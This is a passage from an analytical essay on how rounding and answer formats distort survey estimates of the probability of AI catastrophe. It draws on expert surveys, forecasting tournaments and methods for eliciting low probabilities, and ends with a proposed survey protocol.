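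That result depends on only two of her answers. If the survey had left out the questions she answered with 5 and 15, all her remaining answers would be multiples of 10, and her 10 percent would be interpreted as a range from 5 to 15 percent. If she had written 7 for the pandemic instead of 5, all six answers would be treated as exact, including the 60, which seems to assume too much precision.

The last step is to calculate bounds instead of a single estimate. Suppose four people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5, 10, 10 and 20 percent, and their other answers give the intervals 2.5 to 7.5, 5 to 15, exactly 10, and 17.5 to 22.5. Their average answer is 11.25 percent. The lower ends average 8.75 and the upper ends average 13.75, so their average belief lies between those two numbers.

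Suppose four other people answer 5, 10, 20 and 20, and all round to the nearest 5. Their average answer is higher, at 13.75 percent, but their average belief could be anything from 11.25 to 16.25 percent. The two groups' ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the answers which group is more worried.

These bounds are cautious because they allow for everybody having rounded in the same direction, which is plausible for four people but much less so for a thousand. Adding more people doesn't narrow the bounds.

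### When the intervals come out too wide or too narrow

The fewer questions people answer, the more coarsely they appear to round. Ying applied the rules to 6,713 people whom the Health and Retirement Study asked in 2006 about their chance of living to 75. The share of intervals at most 10 points wide was 94 percent when Ying used all 38 of the survey's probability questions, and 84 percent when Ying used only the health questions.

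This can create a false difference between groups. A European survey asked only 12 such questions, and the rules classified 67 percent of the men in it as rounding to the nearest 10, compared with 25 percent of American men. When Ying cut the American data to 12 randomly chosen questions, the American share rose to 41 percent, although the men and their answers were the same. More than a third of the original gap therefore came from the number of questions. A comparison of ESPAI respondents with the tournament's forecasters, who answered far more questions, would have the same problem.

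Intervals can also be too narrow. The procedure assumes that each person has a single probability in mind. Giustinelli and colleagues point out that it still works if the belief is a range, provided the interval covers the whole range. Their later study of dementia suggests that the interval often wouldn't, because people who had a range in mind typically gave one 20 points wide, and the rules usually produce intervals only 5 or 10 points wide. If Lena thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is "somewhere between 2 and 15 percent", the interval from 7.5 to 12.5 misses most of her range.

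### Rounding near the ends of the scale

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended the procedure using seven rounds of the Health and Retirement Study, from 2002 to 2014, which gave them an average of about 107 answers per person. Because many people answer more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle, they inferred two rounding habits for each person, one for answers from 25 to 75 and one for answers outside that range. They did this separately for questions about health, personal finances and the economy.

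It also requires more evidence before classifying someone as precise, normally at least two unusual answers instead of one. Overestimating people's precision can produce intervals that exclude their true beliefs, while underestimating it only makes the intervals wider than necessary.

If all of Lena's questions count as one subject, her answers of 5 and 15 imply that she rounds to the nearest 5 near the ends. Her 40 and 60 imply only that she rounds to the nearest 10 in the middle. Her 10 still means 7.5 to 12.5, but her 40 now means 35 to 45. If she had said 20 instead of 15, the 5 would have been her only answer near the ends that wasn't a multiple of 10, and her 10 would have meant 5 to 15.

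About half of people overall rounded more finely near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle of the scale. The share ranged from 40 percent for questions about the economy to 61 percent for questions about personal finances.

Inferring a person's rounding habits from their other answers makes sense only if the habits last. Giustinelli and colleagues describe them as quite stable between survey rounds. Between 2004 and 2006, for example, 42 percent of people stayed in the same one of seven rounding categories, and 80 percent stayed in it or moved to a neighbouring one. But many people would stay in the same category by chance, because most belong to just two of the seven. If everyone had drawn a new category at random in 2006, with the categories keeping their sizes, about 30 percent would have landed in the same one and about 71 percent in the same or a neighbouring one.

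So people do have rounding habits, but this measure of them is noisy because it classifies people by their least rounded answer. One answer of 35 changes the category of someone whose other answers are all multiples of ten.

Most figures for AI catastrophe fall near the low end of the scale, where people tend to round to finer steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median and spread for ESPAI's general extinction question that imply at least three quarters of respondents answered 24 percent or less.

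Even this finer rounding is often coarse. The survey's questions about the economy are the closest to AI risk, since they concern events that individuals can't control. On those, the procedure classified about 9 percent of people as rounding to the nearest 1 near the ends, 25 percent to the nearest 5 and 49 percent to the nearest 10. The respondents were Americans over 50, and AI researchers probably round less, because more educated respondents did. But even if half as many researchers rounded to the nearest 10, many answers of 10 would still mean "5 to 15".

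Small numbers are also not much more precise in relative terms. A 10 rounded to the nearest 10, a 5 rounded to the nearest 5 and a 1 rounded to the nearest 1 all cover a range whose top is three times its bottom.

Giustinelli and colleagues found that people use 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5, presumably because some of them think in quarters. Someone who thinks in quarters and says "25 percent" could mean anything from 12.5 to 37.5, while someone who rounds to the nearest 5 could mean only 22.5 to 27.5. Dario Amodei's 25 percent could come from either kind of rounding, and so could many of the answers behind the median of 25 at the February 2026 summit.

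### Modelling the rounding instead

Bounds avoid false precision but are often too wide to be useful. The alternative is to assume a distribution for people's beliefs and a rule for how they round, then estimate the belief behind each answer. Kleinjans and van Soest's model of fifty-fifty answers takes this approach.

Much of the research on when an analyst can compare round figures without modelling each person's reasons for rounding goes back to Heitjan and Rubin, who wrote about "coarse" data in 1991. Giustinelli and colleagues explain the assumption in this literature, called coarsening at random. If a 10 covers beliefs from 5 to 15 percent, the assumption is that everyone with a belief in that range is equally likely to write 10, whether they believe 6 or 11.

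Suppose everyone who says 10 percent believes something between 5 and 15 percent, and twice as many of them are between 5 and 10 as between 10 and 15. If beliefs are evenly spread within each half, their average belief is (2 × 7.5 + 12.5)/3, or about 9.2 percent. This average is much more informative than the range of 5 to 15 percent.

Suppose that half of the people between 5 and 10 write 5 instead, because 5 sounds calmer. People below 10 and people above 10 then contribute equally to the heap at 10, and the average belief behind it is 10 percent. An analyst who assumed coarsening at random would still report 9.2. That error is harmless here, but the analyst couldn't detect it from the heap alone. The assumption fails if people choose between 5 and 10 partly for how the numbers sound, as the "small but not negligible" reading suggests.

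For a single large group, modelling the rounding may not change much. Ying reports that Kleinjans and van Soest found that accounting for rounding had no significant effect on the estimated distribution of beliefs. Comparing two groups is riskier, because one may round more than the other.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions at the same time in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so it is a good test of whether a gap between two groups could arise simply because one used whole percentages and the other used fractions of a percent. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and about eight times as high, 3 percent, among AI experts.

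If the experts held exactly the same beliefs as the superforecasters but rounded to the nearest whole percent, a belief of 0.38 percent would become 0, and the experts would look less worried. If they refused to write 0, it would become 1. Their median would then be about 2.6 times the superforecasters', but still only a third of the 3 percent they actually gave. Refusing to write anything below 3 could explain the rest, but a quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25 percent or less.

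Other questions from the tournament make the explanation weaker still.

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Death of more than 10% of humans | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

At least half of the AI experts were willing to use small fractions of a percent, since they gave 0.02 percent or less for extinction by 2030. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, both groups' medians are well above 1 percent. Rounding to whole percentages could change the superforecasters' median from 2.13 to 2 percent and would leave the experts' at 12 percent, still six times as high.

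The explanation would be much stronger for a group that really did avoid fractions. If people who used only whole percentages, and never 0, had answered the question about 2030, their median would have been at least 1 percent. That is at least ten thousand times the superforecasters' figure, even if the two groups agreed. Comparisons with such a group become less informative as the probability gets smaller.

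Superforecasters may round too. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that the lowest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2030 was exactly 0. He asked whether the form had rounded it or offered only fixed options, since nobody should be infinitely confident that humans will survive. A few zeros hardly affect a median, but a ratio between two people's estimates is meaningless if one of them is 0.

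Sampling error makes this comparison more uncertain than rounding does. If the experts' 3 stands for anything from 2.5 to 3.5, their median is between 6.6 and 9.2 times the superforecasters'. But the 95 percent intervals are 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters' median and 0.49 to 10 percent for the experts'. A rough calculation, which assumes the logarithms of the two medians are normally distributed, suggests the experts' median could be anywhere from 1.3 to 48 times as high. The experts' median is probably higher, since even the low end of that range is above 1, but "eight times" is imprecise.

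These intervals show only how much each group's median might have changed had different people taken part. They don't reflect how unsure each forecaster was, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explained. They are also a poor guide to disagreement within a group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

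Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, but only 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

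Groups of skilled forecasters also disagree. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Even if that meant "about a quarter", or anything from 12.5 to 37.5 percent, the low end would be nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13 percent for AI killing a tenth of humanity. The events differ, since a takeover needn't kill that many people, but rounding can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

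### The same number for different reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own figure is above 90 percent, dislikes the habit of trading P(doom) figures and has asked people to stop. He wants statements that are "informative about how you think things work", and a probability of doom tells you very little about that. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. (Critics of that question reply that several partial measures might be needed together, and that a policy usually lowers a risk without removing it.)

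The tournament offers some support for his complaint. The forecasters most and least worried about AI gave very different figures for extinction, but according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, they agreed surprisingly well on 45 indicators covering the next few years.

Equal figures can be just as misleading. Suppose one person is certain that AI far beyond human ability will arrive this century and gives it a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Another gives such AI only a 20 percent chance of arriving but is certain that it would kill everyone. Both say 20 percent without rounding, so asking them about rounding or putting an interval around their answers would not reveal the disagreement. If a company announced that it had built such a system, the first person would still say 20 percent and the second would say 100 percent.

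## Which ways of asking would show what lies behind a round number?

When a survey asks for a probability in a blank box, a person can write 10 percent without showing how they arrived at it. Researchers have also tried lists of values, ranges, words and odds. Each solves one problem with the blank box but usually creates another.

### Choosing from a list

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited in August 2020. Respondents chose the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI from a list of 33 values, starting at 0.0001 percent.

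On such a list, 7 percent is as easy to choose as 5, and someone who believes the risk is tiny doesn't have to settle for 0 or 1. But from 10 percent upwards the list had only multiples of 5, so a person who believed 12 had to choose 10 or 15, and an analyst can't distinguish this forced rounding from rounding the respondent would have done anyway.

Rob Bensinger thought the many low options made low answers seem normal. He also noticed that the low values came first, so he had to scroll down three pages to see 65 percent, though he doubted that the order mattered much. His objection to the many low options is reasonable, but the list could also have led some people to give higher answers. Its middle value was 20 percent, so a respondent with no opinion who clicked near the middle would have given a fairly high answer.

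Answers from a list can also be very unstable. Spencer Greenberg asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction from any cause within 50 years, with eighteen options, six of them below 1 percent. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that the same wording produced medians of 1 percent and 0.00001 percent (1 in 10 million), each from more than 200 people. The lower median came from the first survey. According to *The case for reducing existential risk*, three replications all gave higher medians, up to 1 percent.

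The two medians differ by a factor of 100,000, but opinion may have differed much less. In each of these surveys, more than 30 percent of people put the chance below 1 in 10 million. So even in the survey with the highest median, fewer than one in five respondents would need to switch to a tiny answer to bring the median down to 1 in 10 million. A small shift in answers can also move ESPAI's median from 5 to 10 percent, but the jump can be much larger on a list that includes tiny values.

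### Choosing a range

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey of March 2026, offered seven ranges: under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and above 95. Respondents can choose a range quickly, without pretending to have an exact figure.

Answer ranges also hide the heaps. People who would have typed 5, 10 or 15 all choose "5–20%", and people who put the chance at 4 percent or at one in a million all choose "under 5%". The edges of the ranges are badly placed too, because most of them are popular answers. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent could choose either of two ranges.

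The median answer was in the 40–60 percent range before the event and in the 60–80 percent range after it. The paper's abstract gives the medians as 50 and 70 percent, the midpoints of those ranges, though perhaps no respondent had either round number in mind.

Comparing ranges is also a poor way to measure how much people changed their minds. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61 percent stayed in the same range, which would include anyone who went from 41 to 59 percent. Someone who went from 59 to 61 percent would count as having moved up by 20 points.

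Ranges such as 3–7, 7–15 and 15–35 percent would work better, because few people give the numbers at their edges. Almost everyone who would have typed 10 would then choose 7–15. But we still wouldn't know whether someone who chose that range would have typed 10 or 12, or why.

### Adding words

The Harvard survey printed a description next to each range, such as "unlikely" for 5–20 percent and "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60. A respondent could therefore choose by the words and ignore the numbers. Asking for a number first and a phrase afterwards is more informative, because the two can be badly mismatched.

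In an early Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 66 percent of US adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that when the think tank asked for a percentage in 2023, the median answer was 15 percent, which means at least half of adults answered 15 percent or more. If opinion hadn't changed between the polls and both questions covered the same period, these two groups would overlap by at least 16 percent of adults, who would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also given it a chance of 15 percent or more.

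These were separate polls, so we can't identify those people. A survey that asked each person for both a number and a phrase would show whether people who answer 10 choose "small but worth acting on" or "not at all likely". Some people would choose a phrase to match the number they had just written, which would make the two answers look more consistent than they are.

### Asking for "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect of format when they surveyed 912 college graduates in connection with the 2022 persuasion tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

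In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to estimate extinction risks by filling in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for AI had been 2 percent, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000.

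The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which was responsible. One argued that people hear odds mostly about rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages about elections. Another thought that a list of rare events would pull answers down whatever the format, and suggested a test. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning, and another would see more common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die or 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause, and if only the second did, the format would be.

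An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most of them already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. The first commenter agreed but said that a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would still change the picture completely.

Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025 that, to her knowledge, researchers had seen the effect only once. She added that even if it were widespread, the lower answers might not be more reliable. No one appears to have published a replication since. Greenberg's surveys are a reason to wait for a replication, because his first median was also tiny but his own replications gave much higher figures.

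These graduates probably had no settled figure in mind, since a change of format could lower their answers by a factor of 600,000. I wouldn't take either the 2 percent or the 1 in 30 million as what they believed.

Odds have round numbers too, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. "One in a million" is an everyday phrase for something that practically never happens, so it could be as much a label as 5 percent. Researchers haven't settled on a better method. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the field doesn't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and testing methods for doing this as one of five research aims.

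### A lowest and a highest value

A survey can keep the blank box and add two more, for the lowest and highest probabilities that the person would find reasonable. Suppose three people say 10 percent. The first adds 9 and 12, the second adds 2 and 15, and the third adds 0.1 and 60. The first has a fairly exact view and the third has hardly any, a difference that their answers of 10 percent would not show.

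A question that asks for low and high estimates has to make clear that it is about the probability. If it asks how low or high "the risk" could be, some people will answer 0 and 100 because the catastrophe will either happen or not. The low and high estimates will often be round as well, like the "10 to 50 percent" that one person gave in the 2021 survey. A narrow range also doesn't prove that someone has thought hard. A person who uses 10 to mean "small but not negligible" might add 5 and 20 because they sound that way too.

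It's quicker to ask how confident people are in their number. Clarke and colleagues used a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for being as certain as one is about the probabilities of a fair die. The die is a good example because it shows that the question is about doubt in the number, not in the event. The median answer was 2, so even specialists had little confidence in their estimates of how likely each of several scenarios was if a catastrophe happened. Clarke and colleagues also asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which should have removed some answers made up on the spot.

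The Harvard survey's scale was less clear because it ran from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view", and a person can be stubborn about a guess. Neither scale measures how wide a range of probabilities the respondent finds plausible. Someone who reports a confidence of 2 out of 6 could have in mind a range of 5 to 20 percent or 1 to 50 percent.

### Lohn's three shares

Lohn's questions about the evidence divide a person's view into three shares: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. He calls the first share the catastrophe's Belief. Its Plausibility is the Belief plus the ignorance, which is everything the evidence doesn't rule out. In his example of a die with three unseen sides, a star has a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6.

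Lohn's formula calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the share for catastrophe by the sum of the shares for and against it. If someone now says "10 percent", their share against must be nine times their share for, but their share for ignorance could be anything below 100 percent.

| Ignorance | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
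| 50% | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

All four rows would appear as 10 percent in an ordinary survey. To find the right row, Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the person has. Someone who says "about a tenth" belongs in the 90 percent row.

The method could also clarify disagreements. Lohn considers two groups that put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1 and 25 percent. Both could have a Belief of 0.05 percent if the first group had 49.95 percent against and 50 percent ignorance, and the second had 0.15 percent against and 99.8 percent ignorance. They would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe, but not on the case against it or how much is unknown.

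But the formula can give absurd results. A person who says 10 percent may mean that there is some evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and a great deal that they don't know. Their shares are 10, 0 and 90 percent, and the formula gives a probability of 10/(10 + 0), or 100 percent. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 55 percent. Anyone who uses the method should therefore publish the shares along with any probability calculated from them.

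Combining many people's answers is also risky. Dempster's rule, which Lohn describes, treats each person as an independent source of evidence. If 22 people each report 10 percent evidence for, none against and 90 percent ignorance, their combined ignorance is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or about 10 percent, and their combined Belief is the other 90 percent. That might make sense for 22 separate witnesses to a crime, but AI researchers have mostly seen the same evidence. For people who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

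### Telling people to avoid round numbers

Asking people not to use round numbers would be the easiest way to get rid of heaps. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions about events in 2024 to four models of that period, which are far weaker than today's. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other versions of the request, one of which told the models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers".

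With that instruction, the models' Brier scores were 0.011 (roughly 5 percent) worse than with the plain request. The difference could easily be chance, given how many versions the researchers tested. Asking for a range before the final probability made no clear difference either. A longer set of instructions that asked for odds made the forecasts significantly worse, but it also included several other steps, so asking for odds may not be the cause. Language models aren't people, so these results are weak evidence about how a survey respondent would react, but they don't support using the instruction.

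There is also a reason to expect it to fail. Suppose some people can't narrow their estimate beyond "about 10 percent", and that the best figures they could have reached with more thought are spread evenly from 7.5 to 12.5. If they all write 10, their average squared error is 5²/12, or about 2.1 squared percentage points. If they avoid 10 by choosing 8, 9, 11 or 12 at random, their answers look more precise, but the average squared error rises by 2.5, to about 4.6.

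The instruction helps only people who have a more precise figure in mind and would otherwise have rounded it. It also hides everyone else's rounding from the analyst. Under Manski and Molinari's rules, a person who writes 11 even once counts as giving exact answers throughout.

### A protocol for the next survey

A survey like ESPAI could keep its blank box and also ask a random quarter of respondents a few short questions. In a survey the size of the 2023 round, that would be almost 700 people. If 15 percent of them answered 10, researchers could examine about 100 of those answers.

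1. **Ask for the number as before.** Name one event and one deadline, and let people type decimals. The answers then remain comparable with those from earlier rounds.
2. **Ask how exact it is.** People say whether the number is exact, rounded or part of a range, and give the lowest and highest probabilities they would find reasonable. They may revise their first answer, but the researchers keep both.
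3. **Ask for a phrase.** The options include "too small to matter", "small but worth acting on" and "I have no idea". Anyone who answered 50 also says whether they meant an even chance.
4. **Ask about the evidence.** People rate the evidence for and against a catastrophe, and say how much of the necessary information they think they have.
5. **Change the event.** Later in the survey, people give a probability for a narrower event, such as extinction alone. A considered estimate should usually fall.
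6. **Test the format on other respondents.** Separate random groups answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with examples of either rare or common events. Comparing all four combinations would show whether the format or the examples lower the answers.
7. **Publish the count at every value.** For each version of the question, a table shows how many people answered 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 7, 10 and every other number that anyone gave. An anonymised file links each person's number to their other answers, so that readers can check how many of the 10s came from people who meant 10.
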